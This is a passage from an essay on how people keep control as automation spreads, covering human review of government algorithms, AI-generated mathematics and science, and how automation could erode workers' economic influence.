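All these rules assume that a reviewer with enough time, training and authority will catch the machine's mistakes. Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies from around the world and argued that they have two flaws.

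People mostly can't do what human review policies ask of them. They follow automated advice when it is wrong and reject it when it is right, and neither explanations nor training reliably fixes this. Rules against "solely" automated decisions can backfire, because an agency can satisfy them by adding a person who doesn't improve the results. Requiring "meaningful" involvement helps only if someone knows what counts as meaningful.

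The other flaw is that a promise of human oversight, though meant to protect people, can lead officials to accept unreliable software they might otherwise have rejected. They agree to it because a person will have the final say. When the software goes wrong, they can blame that person.

In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, although the company kept its method secret and the defendant couldn't examine it. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and relied on judges to use their own discretion rather than let the score determine the sentence. It had no evidence on whether judges can disregard a score once they have seen it.

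Green has good reason to say that nobody should assume oversight works. If he means that it never does, he goes further than the evidence. In the experiments that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed, people with AI did better on average than people alone, though worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because one would need to know whether agencies would have given up the software if they couldn't have promised a human reviewer. Some would surely have bought it anyway and left the reviewer out.

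### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure that she had little power to prevent. This can happen to a reviewer. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system and its makers at a person's expense.

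One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, who had acted reasonably given what the panel showed them.

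A more recent accident is less clear-cut. In March 2018 a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Investigators also found that the software had detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash but failed to identify her correctly, and that Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to stay off whenever the software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

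The safety driver had the power to brake, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, watching a machine that rarely needs help, and only she faced criminal charges.

Oversight rules could create more jobs whose holders are blamed for outcomes they can't change, because an organisation that has to name a competent overseer can then give that person's name to investigators. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule that nobody should be responsible for what she can't change would prevent this, but only if somebody checks, before an accident happens, what the overseer can change.

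### Better safeguards than a reviewer

One alternative, already in Article 22, is to let the affected person contest the decision. The officer has 199 other cases to review, while the widow whose payment the benefits agency stopped has the letter about her brother's loan and a strong reason to produce it.

But many people don't appeal. If 20 people a day wrongly lose their benefits and three of them contest it successfully, the other 17 remain without benefits, and they are likely to include people who are ill, frightened or unable to follow the letter they received. Hundreds of thousands of people in Australia's Robodebt affair, and tens of thousands in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, faced wrongful demands even though formal routes of appeal existed. To contest a decision, people also need to know how it was reached. In 2025 the CJEU ruled in another credit case that people are entitled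 to an explanation, in a form they can understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Whoever hears the appeal should preferably look at the evidence before the score, or they may anchor on the score as the first reviewer did.

Green proposes that before an agency uses the software, it should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and produce evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. The public could then examine and reject the plan. The benefits agency, for example, could test its officers on old cases where the right answer is known, including some with wrong recommendations. The officers would review them under normal working conditions, at 126 seconds each. If they caught only two in ten of the wrong recommendations, the agency couldn't count their review as a safeguard.

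This is the best of the available ideas because it replaces an assumption with a measurement. But people who know they are in a trial pay more attention than they will during routine work a year later, so the agency would have to repeat the test. Somebody outside the agency should decide what counts as a pass.

People can also control the criteria instead of reviewing individual cases. Legislators or a public board could decide what evidence the software must consider, how certain a prediction must be before the software flags anyone, and how many wrongly stopped payments are tolerable. Suppose the agency checks 10,000 claims a month, and raising the threshold cuts wrongful stops from 400 to 100 but lets 200 more improper payments through. Choosing between those outcomes is also a matter of judgment in the economists' sense, and no officer can make that choice from a single file.

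However well the board chooses the criteria, some claimants will have circumstances that nobody thought of, and they will still need a person who can listen and change the result. Good criteria would make that person's workload much smaller.

### What an auditor could measure

An auditor can't see whether the officer is thinking, but she can measure how long reviews take, how often reviewers disagree with the software, and how many planted errors they catch. She can also check whether anyone can stop the system. Guidance from ADGM, the Abu Dhabi financial centre, recommends recording how often reviewers accept or reject the AI's output and why, raising an alert when they routinely agree, and being able to halt the processing temporarily or permanently.

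Review time is easy to collect and can expose reviews that were too short to be real, such as 30 seconds for a 100-page report. Auditors can learn very little else from it. An officer who spends 126 seconds on every case can have the same average as one who saves most of her time for the hard ones. Software can also record only how long a file was open, and the officer may not have been reading it during that time.

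The override rate has the problems already seen with the Polish and Spanish systems. An alert for routine agreement may add another, because reviewers who know about the alert can reject a few recommendations to avoid triggering it.

Planting errors comes closer to measuring whether reviewers really check cases, but an auditor who counts only the errors caught will favour reviewers who reject too many flags. Suppose three officers each review 200 flags, of which 20 are wrong, and all three take 126 seconds per case.

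| | Override rate | Wrong flags caught | Correct flags rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful officer | 10% | 16 of 20 | 4 of 180 |
| Officer who rejects at random | 10% | 2 of 20 | 18 of 180 |
| Overcautious officer | 40% | 18 of 20 | 62 of 180 |

Review time doesn't distinguish any of the officers from one another, and the override rate doesn't distinguish the careful officer from the one who decides at random. The overcautious officer catches the most errors, but she also rejects 62 correct recommendations. The auditor therefore has to plant correct cases as well as wrong ones. She also has to vary the errors, because she can plant only mistakes she has thought of, and the most harmful ones may be of a kind that nobody at the agency has noticed.

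To check who has the power to stop the system, an auditor can start with the documents, looking for who may switch it off and whether that person needs permission from the manager who bought it. If nobody has ever switched it off, the system may never have needed stopping, or staff may not have dared to stop it. The auditor could learn more from a drill in which the agency turns the software off for a day without warning and sees whether its staff can still decide claims. If they can't, people will lose payments while the system is down, and the manager with the legal power to stop it will hesitate to do so. Even if the drill succeeds, staff who coped for one day by putting off the difficult claims might not manage for a month.

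## Science: prediction without human understanding

Scientists often have nothing to compare a machine's answer with, because they are using the machine to find out something nobody knows. A benefits agency, by contrast, can check its software's decisions against its own rules.

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. If people asked it for a vaccine against a new virus, it would supply one that works, and they would be right to use it. But somebody would still have to decide what to ask, and nobody could explain why the vaccine works, or continue the research if the oracle disappeared.

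Scientists choose questions, check results and understand them, and a machine can affect each of these roles separately. A medical team could choose to work on malaria and confirm in a clinical trial that the oracle's vaccine protects people, without understanding how it works.

### Methods that people cannot follow

The philosopher Paul Humphreys wrote about this problem years before large language models. He called a process essentially epistemically opaque to a person if her nature makes it impossible for her to know everything about it that bears on whether its results are right. A weather simulation with billions of steps is opaque in this way because nobody, including the scientist who wrote the program, lives long enough to follow them all.

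People have to understand and evaluate scientific methods that go beyond their own abilities, a situation Humphreys called the "anthropocentric predicament". Telescopes had long outdone human eyes, but people still did the reasoning. Humphreys thought computational methods were pushing people away from the centre of reasoning too.

Neural networks, the systems behind most current AI, make this problem worse. Ratti (2026) explains why using Humphreys's idea of representational opacity in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. In a traditional scientific model, one variable usually represents one thing, such as the thickness of the brain's cortex. In a neural network, many nodes together represent one feature, and each node helps to represent many features. A psychiatrist therefore can't point to the part of the network that represents cortical thickness,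 and some of what the network has learned may not match any human concept.

Ratti accepts most of this but denies that scientists therefore lose control. He adapts two conditions from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, and holds that scientists have epistemic control over a method to the extent that it responds to their field's standards (tracking) and at least some scientists can follow how it reached its result (tracing).

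How much control scientists need depends on their goal. In cancer genomics, a large network is too opaque to show biologists which molecules act on which others to produce the disease. If they only want to sort tumours into types, they can still check the network's types against clinical and laboratory measurements.

Scientists also make many choices before a network has learned anything, and Ratti thinks Humphreys overlooked these. One choice is how to score the network. Precision is the share of its tumour warnings that are right, and recall is the share of real tumours that it catches. A common score combines precision P and recall R as

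(1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

where a larger β gives more weight to recall. Suppose one network has a precision of 90% and a recall of 60%, and another has the reverse. With β set to 1 they tie at 0.72. With β set to 2 the second network wins by 0.82 to 0.64, and with β set to 0.5 the first wins by the same margin. Whoever picks β has decided how bad a missed tumour is compared with a false alarm. This is judgment in the economists' sense, and she can exercise it without understanding what goes on inside either network.

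That is a good reply to Humphreys when scientists build the network themselves. It works less well when they rent a general-purpose model from a company, because the company's engineers made most of the choices. Ratti also concedes that tools influence the people who use them. Molecular biologists have traditionally looked for mechanisms, but networks are good at classification, so biologists who adopt them may drift towards questions about classification without anyone having decided that they should.

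### Finding, checking and digesting a proof

The three roles are unusually clear in mathematics. Someone has to find a proof, someone has to verify it, and mathematicians then have to digest it, which means working out why the theorem is true and what else the ideas in the proof could solve. For most of history, the same small group of people did all three.

Machines can now find proofs. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 took a few hours and about thirty attempts to solve a combinatorics problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked on for several weeks. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a much bigger result on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to the company, an unreleased model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 more to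 formalise and verify it (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*).

Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that a proof which passes this check is trustworthy only if the problem is stated correctly in Lean. This is easy to get wrong. For example, if a programmer declares her variables as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0. She could then get Lean to confirm that subtracting one number from another never gives a negative result. Every step would be valid, but the claim would be false as most people read it. Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, and for a research problem that can take a specialist.

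Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean version of each argument. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

Digesting a proof, which means understanding why it works, is harder to hand over to a machine. In the 1970s Appel and Haken proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ, using a computer to check more cases than a person could. Mathematicians argued about whether this was a real proof. According to Heidari and Mohseni, they came to accept it partly because people had designed the overall strategy and could understand the program that checked the cases. An AI's proof may come with no strategy that any person understands. A mathematician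 who checks it line by line may learn that the theorem is true without learning why, so she gains no new method to try on the next problem.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI also claims that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

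Outsiders can't test that claim because OpenAI hasn't released the model or, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the prompts. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that a panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted had asked AI companies to disclose both. The panel has not endorsed the results.

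The number of results that a computer has checked is also unclear. OpenAI's announcement mentions Lean versions of "many" proofs without giving a number. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports 300 formalised results, which would be 42% of the manuscripts or 81% of the families, depending on what counts as a result. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results were released without full verification. That would leave about half fully verified, which is closer to 42% than to 81%.

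Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three papers within 24 hours of release. One contained a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two relied on the same faulty construction. OpenAI also revised 14 more. These 17 papers are about 2% of the manuscripts, but they include only the mistakes that the company noticed and dealt with in a day, so the number of remaining mistakes is unknown.

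Some mathematicians were amazed by what they read, including a manuscript claiming that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros whose real part is greater than 7/8. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who did this would win "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, would lower that bound to 1/2.

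Others found little they could use yet. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field. He thought seven were relevant and found only one that Lean had verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the verified papers first. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even going through the abstracts, about 40 pages in all, overwhelming.

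The solutions were also hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among those solved and tried to read the solution. He found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. If a specialist needs one month to digest each family of results, digesting the whole release would take 31 years of specialists' time.

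The Association for Human Mathematics responded to the release by calling on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and described it as a demonstration of power rather than science. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners had already warned, in an open letter after the Navier–Stokes announcement, that the industry's race to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that the October release had wiped out the research programmes of some early-career mathematicians, and that others were now afraid to discuss their work. He isn't neutral, since he has accused OpenAI of using his ideas on Navier–Stokes, which the company denies. But the fear could do damage even if it is unjustified, because mathematicians digest new ideas largely by talking to each other.

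OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding what AI systems have proved, which will help mathematicians work through the answers. The company also chose the 4,000 problems and decided when to publish. So even where people still do the understanding, OpenAI has had a large say in what they spend the next few years trying to understand.

### How AI tools change what scientists study

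Research in other fields had begun to change well before this release. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics studied and 22% less engagement between scientists.

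These are comparisons rather than experiments. Ambitious scientists in rich laboratories probably take up new tools first and would have published more anyway, so we shouldn't expect AI to triple an average scientist's output. The narrowing is also small, but the way it seems to come about is worrying. AI works best on topics with plenty of data, and scientists who move to those topics publish more and are cited more. Each move makes sense for the individual scientist, but the field ends up exploring less without anyone having chosen that.

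Heidari and Mohseni note that the narrowing may be specific to current tools, since a more capable system could deliberately vary its assumptions and methods. Someone would still have to ask the system to do this.

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue that AI can lead scientists to believe they understand more than they do. A biologist whose model predicts protein shapes very accurately may believe she knows why proteins fold as they do. She may think she is considering every hypothesis worth testing, when she is considering only those her tools can test. She may also think the tool has no point of view, although it reflects the data and the people that produced it.

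Messeri and Crockett base their argument on psychology and the social study of science, and they didn't measure how often working scientists have these illusions. The shrinking range of topics could mean that scientists confuse "testable with AI" with "worth testing", but it could also mean that they know the difference and want the citations.

### How much AI research machines lead

AI companies are automating their own research and publishing figures on their progress. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising. Anthropic produced this figure itself, using ratings from its own models. The increase would still be large if the ratings were off by a factor of two, unless the models' standard for "leading" changed during that period.

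OpenAI uses a different measure. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. This too is the company's own assessment. OpenAI added that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to intervene.

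Neither figure measures the quality of the machines' research, and a small independent test suggests some caution about it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

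Two papers are too few to give a failure rate, and both companies have released stronger models since. In this test, the agents could carry out the research, but it took people who understood the subject to see that the results weren't acceptable. The companies' percentages don't reflect that need for expertise, and a laboratory that had let those people go might have accepted both papers.

### Direction without understanding

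One optimistic response is that if machines take over finding and checking, people can move up to deciding what is worth finding out. Goldfarb expects a similar shift toward more general decisions elsewhere in the economy.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that as ideas become very easy to generate, the means of testing them become the bottleneck. An AI system can propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but somebody has to choose which ones to test, because each needs years of trials with human volunteers. By one estimate the paper cites, bringing a new drug to market costs about $2.6 billion.

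People can make some of these choices well without understanding the science. A patients' group doesn't need any chemistry to say that chronic pain deserves more money than baldness. But Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, want human scientists and AI agents to set priorities together, partly through markets in which both negotiate for laboratory time and money.

Jeannot is more pessimistic. He describes research changing from a craft, in which one person follows a question from beginning to end, to a pipeline that people supervise. He compares the likely result to chess, where grandmasters trust a strong engine's move because the engine wins, though in complex positions they can't always say why the move is good. Scientists with a theory they trusted but didn't understand could use its predictions but couldn't argue about it, extend it or know when it was about to fail.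 Jeannot also expects that if a machine does in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, universities will train fewer students, and eventually too few people will be able to correct the machine.

The patients' group shows where the two positions differ. Suppose the group has decided to focus on chronic pain and asks an AI system for the ten most promising lines of research. The members can't follow the papers, so they read the system's ten summaries and fund the one that sounds best. They have full authority over the money, but the system has in effect made the choice by how it wrote the summaries. They still control the goal of reducing pain, at least until they need to know whether the research is making progress.

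Understanding also affects which goals people can think of. Nobody could have asked for a gene therapy before biologists discovered genes. If no one can understand the next discovery of that kind, people can't form new goals based on it and will keep choosing among the goals they already have. The optimists are right that people can keep broad goals without much understanding, but their case is weaker for the choices between the broad goal and the result, which make up most of what scientists now decide.

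### A framework for when AI is better

Heidari and Mohseni try to say what people should keep for themselves if AI does the main work of science better than they do, with fewer mistakes, less bias and less wasted effort. They assume AI can already do this so that their argument will still hold as AI improves. They argue that one indispensable aim of science is durable, collective human understanding in the service of human ends. "Collective" means that the members of a community understand the science between them, without any one person having to understand all of it. "Durable" means that each generation passes on the ability to understand it.

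Under one proposed test, scientists should delegate a task to an automated system only if their community can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and will keep the skills to do so. The test also requires that accountable people continue to decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

Under this test, software can search the literature for a systematic review, because the understanding comes from combining the studies. It can also rerun analyses and check proofs that people wrote. It can't replace an ethnographer who lives among the people she studies, because her relationship with them is the method.

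Heidari and Mohseni separate verified findings from understood ones to deal with results that arrive faster than people can absorb them. A finding is verified when somebody has checked it by methods the field accepts, and understood when members of the field can also explain, defend and contest it. The Lean-checked papers in OpenAI's release would count as verified but not yet understood. Under this scheme, any later paper that relied on one would have to say so, and funders would pay people to explain such findings, starting with those whose failure would do the most harm.

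Heidari and Mohseni answer five objections. The most serious is that people will die if science slows down. If AI could find a cure years sooner, it seems monstrous to wait until somebody understands it. They reply that nobody has to wait. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding it, and a treatment that works in trials can go into use while researchers look for the explanation. In an emergency, representatives of the public could even suspend the demand for understanding during the research itself. They admit that seeking an explanation still has a cost, because money spent on explaining a cure that already works can't be spent on finding the next one.

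Another objection is that scientists have always relied on experts they can't check. The reply is that when a physicist trusts a chemist, the chemist still understands the work, and others can question the chemist and hold them to account. This is only partly convincing, because people can question an AI system too. The important difference is whether any person can tell when the answers are wrong.

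A critic might also say that science loses understanding all the time, since few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni respond that when scientists gave up such tasks, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as the specialists who write the software. AI can take over both a task and the checking that would expose its mistakes, leaving nobody who understands the task.

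One objection to requiring human understanding is that AI systems that can explain and criticise scientific claims should perhaps count as members of the scientific community, so that their understanding is part of its understanding. Heidari and Mohseni don't rule out membership one day, but they point out that a society can't decide what to do, or contest what it is told, using understanding that only its machines have. A second objection is that an AI system that knew people's values perfectly might choose research questions better than funders do. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to predicting an election with certainty. Announcing the predicted winner wouldn't replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from people having deliberated and voted. The comparison fits large decisions, such as how much to spend on cancer, but it fits the choice of which protein to study next much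 less well, and they agree that people can delegate many routine choices.

The framework would be difficult to enforce because nobody can see whether a scientist formed her own interpretation before she asked an AI system for one. Heidari and Mohseni therefore put more weight on what others can test, such as whether she can defend her work in an examination or a talk without help. The framework also doesn't bind companies that publish outside the journals, as OpenAI did.

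Heidari and Mohseni's own paper is a fair test of their idea. In a statement at the end, Heidari discloses that Claude identified four of the main objections and suggested wording for both the central definition and the two-part test, which she adopted with minor changes. She wrote the thesis, the outline and the first draft without AI. By their standard, this use of Claude is acceptable if she and Mohseni can explain and defend the argument without it, which readers can find out only by asking them.

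## The economy: work, spending and ownership as sources of influence

People influence the economy even though nobody understands all of it, because employers need their work, shops want their spending and businesses need their investment. A nurse can leave a hospital that underpays her, a shopper can stop buying from a company she dislikes, and an investor can move her savings from a coal mine to a solar farm.

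In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) list strikes, boycotts and ethical purchases among the ways people deliberately steer an economy, but they think the influence people have without trying matters more. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because customers have money to spend on it, and that money comes mainly from wages. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. These figures overlap because people spend much of what they earn. So if machines replace people at work, people may lose influence as customers too.

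### Wages and the price of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work, including physical and social work, given a finite amount of computing power. The model assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit and that markets are competitive, so workers and the owners of computers earn what they add to output.

For any task, people and machines can then substitute for each other at a fixed rate. Suppose a computer needs 50 units of computing to do what a loan officer does in an hour. Then

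loan work done = hours worked by officers + units of computing ÷ 50

If a unit of computing costs 1 and a machine needs 50 units to do an hour of an officer's work, the bank won't pay her more than 50 an hour for it. But she may have another skill that is harder to reproduce. If a machine needs 80 units to do an hour of negotiating with struggling borrowers, she can earn up to 80 an hour by doing that instead.

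Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of work. A growing economy needs ever more bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, and the price of this work would rise without limit if only people could do it. Supplementary work is everything the economy can grow without, perhaps including hospitality and live performance. He shows that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people can't do enough of it to keep up with the rest of the economy. Some supplementary work may be left to people, but only where they cost less than the machines, so the cost of the machines also limits their wages.

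In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, write Q for the computing power available, H for all human work measured in units of computing, and A for what one unit adds to output. Then

output = A × (Q + H)

labour's share of income = H ÷ (Q + H)

Suppose A is 1, H is 60 and Q is 40. Output is 100, and workers earn 60 of it. If Q grows to 1,140, output rises to 1,200. Workers still earn 60, but that is now 5% of output, and their share keeps falling towards zero as Q grows.

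Bakers today can stop production by walking out, because ovens make no bread without them. In Restrepo's limiting economy, human and machine work add up, so if everybody went on strike when output was 1,200, it would only fall to 1,140. Wages in that economy would be no lower than before, but workers would have lost nearly all their power to bargain by withholding work, which is what Restrepo's title refers to.

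He also argues that total wages can't end up below their level in an economy without AI. A group of workers could set up a zone with no AI and produce what they used to. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving them into it would raise total output, which contradicts the assumption that markets are already efficient. This argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land, the workers have to outbid the AI economy for it.

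Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are less sure that workers gain. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has none, but today's economy is already partly automated, and moving from here to full automation might lower wages. They also point out that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to stop markets from paying workers what they contribute. Even in Restrepo's model, only total wages hold up, so a translator may lose a great deal while an electrician gains.

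A slow start to automation is weak evidence that the rest will be slow. Restrepo finds that wages change gradually if computing power is what limits automation, but that if the limit is a lack of suitable software, a worker's pay drops suddenly once a program can do the last task that only people like her could do. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar result for companies. Firms might first replace some of their staff, so that unemployment rises slowly, and firms run entirely by machines might then become cheap enough to drive out those that still rely on people.

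### If some work stays human

Some work may be impossible to automate usefully. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where people pay to watch humans struggle. But such work protects labour's share of income only if the economy can't grow without it. In an economy with billions of machines and a few thousand footballers, almost all income would still go to the machines' owners.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, considers physical work that is essential and that only people can do. He assumes that output is

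A × C^(1 − β) × P^β

where C is thinking work, which machines do, and P is physical work. With this formula, physical workers always get a share β of income, however many machines there are. If β is 0.5, they get half, and their wages rise with output. Because the two kinds of work multiply, they can also still bring production to a halt.

The result depends on machines never learning the physical work. In Bara's numerical example they do learn it, but it takes ten million times as much computing as the thinking does. With computing power growing by about 22% a year, machines take over the thinking after 11.5 years, which cuts labour's share from 100% to 50%, and the physical work after 92 years, which cuts it to zero. These figures are rough and illustrative. If computing power doubled every year instead, machines would take over the physical work after about 27 years.

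People may also find new work. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share dips as AI spreads, then settles at about 40% if no new human tasks appear, or about 60% if enough appear to balance the losses.

Wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the decline in labour's share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, because workers with more machinery produce more. They think further automation would still raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they examined. Higher wages improve living standards, but employers can pay workers more and still find them easier to do without.

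### People who own no capital

Suppose total income is 100, with 60 going to labour and 40 to the owners of capital. Half the population owns no capital but does half the work, so it earns 30. Suppose labour's share then falls to 5%. The table shows the income of the half without capital, first if the economy stays the same size and then if it grows twelvefold, as in the example from Restrepo's model. In the last two rows, the government taxes income from capital and divides the revenue equally among everyone.

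| | Economy stays at 100 | Economy grows to 1,200 | Share of all income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour gets 60% | 30 | 360 | 30% |
| Labour gets 5%, no redistribution | 2.5 | 30 | 2.5% |
| Labour gets 5%, 20% tax on capital | 12 | 144 | 12% |
| Labour gets 5%, 58% tax on capital | 30 | 360 | 30% |

Without growth or redistribution, these people lose eleven-twelfths of their purchasing power. With twelvefold growth they still have 30, so at unchanged prices they can buy what they bought before. But companies that once got almost a third of their sales from these people now get a fortieth, so the companies have much less reason to make what these people want.

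Prices might change too. The half that owns capital now has 1,170 to spend instead of 70, and it will bid up the price of anything in fixed supply, such as homes near a city centre. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay well off but lose economic influence compared with others, and absolute disempowerment when they struggle to meet basic needs. In this example, rising housing costs could turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment.

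If the economy grows, a 20% tax on capital makes the non-owners nearly five times as rich as they were at the start, but their share of spending is still less than half what it was. Restoring that share takes a 58% tax. At either rate, they have exchanged wages, which they could bargain over by threatening to leave their jobs, for an income that the government decides. They can't threaten to withhold the tax that funds this income, because other people pay it.

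Workers could try to save and become owners themselves. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) explains why this may fail even if some human jobs still pay well. Near full automation, so few of these jobs remain that total labour income collapses, and workers' savings collapse with it. People who want to buy capital out of their wages would have to do it before then.

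The figure of half the population is a simplification, but a plausible one. Trammell reports in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no shares in 2022.

### Jobs and adoption in 2026

Employers in 2026 still depend heavily on human workers. Census figures show that 22% of American firms use AI, up from 18% eight months earlier, as discussed in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026). Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year before. But the share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profit was flat at 37%.

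The clearest sign of trouble is among workers starting their careers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The first version of the study, a year earlier, used payroll records and put the gap at 13%. It found no such decline among older workers in the same occupations.

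As the title suggests, this is compatible with no visible effect on total employment. If young people in exposed jobs make up, say, 2% of all workers, a 19% gap amounts to less than 0.4% of employment, which is easy to miss in national statistics. The cause is also open to dispute. Software companies, which employ many young people in exposed jobs, hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. The paper's comparisons can remove some of these influences but probably not all.

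Other researchers have looked for displacement and not found it. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, and reported in 2025 that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of them. The Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption of the American labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. These are careful studies, but their data end before companies began to use agents widely, so they provide little evidence about 2026.

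Software development may show why AI hasn't replaced more people despite large gains on single tasks. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Something other than writing code limited releases. If it was human work, such as review or deciding what to build, developers who do that work are still in a strong position.

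None of these studies measures bargaining power directly. In Restrepo's model, an employer's option to use a machine instead limits a worker's pay even if she keeps her job. An employer who can credibly threaten to automate may get what he wants from workers without dismissing anyone, and employment figures won't show this influence.

### When software buys, hires and sets prices

People also steer an economy through what they buy, and software can increase their influence. If a woman tells a shopping agent never to buy from companies that test on animals, it can check every supplier each time, which she would never do herself. But if she only tells it to get washing powder, the agent's developer has in effect chosen the brand by designing the ranking. If ten million customers give the same short instruction, the developer has a large say in which manufacturers survive. A small bank has the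 same problem when it buys a scoring product with a cut-off that somebody else chose.

Many separate decisions by software can also add up to a result nobody intended. Suppose ten employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in 170,000. If all ten use the same screening program and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance rises to 30%. In financial markets, unintended results can build up within minutes. On 6 May 2010, an automated program sold a large block of futures without regard to price, other programs reacted, and the main American share indexes briefly fell by about 9%.

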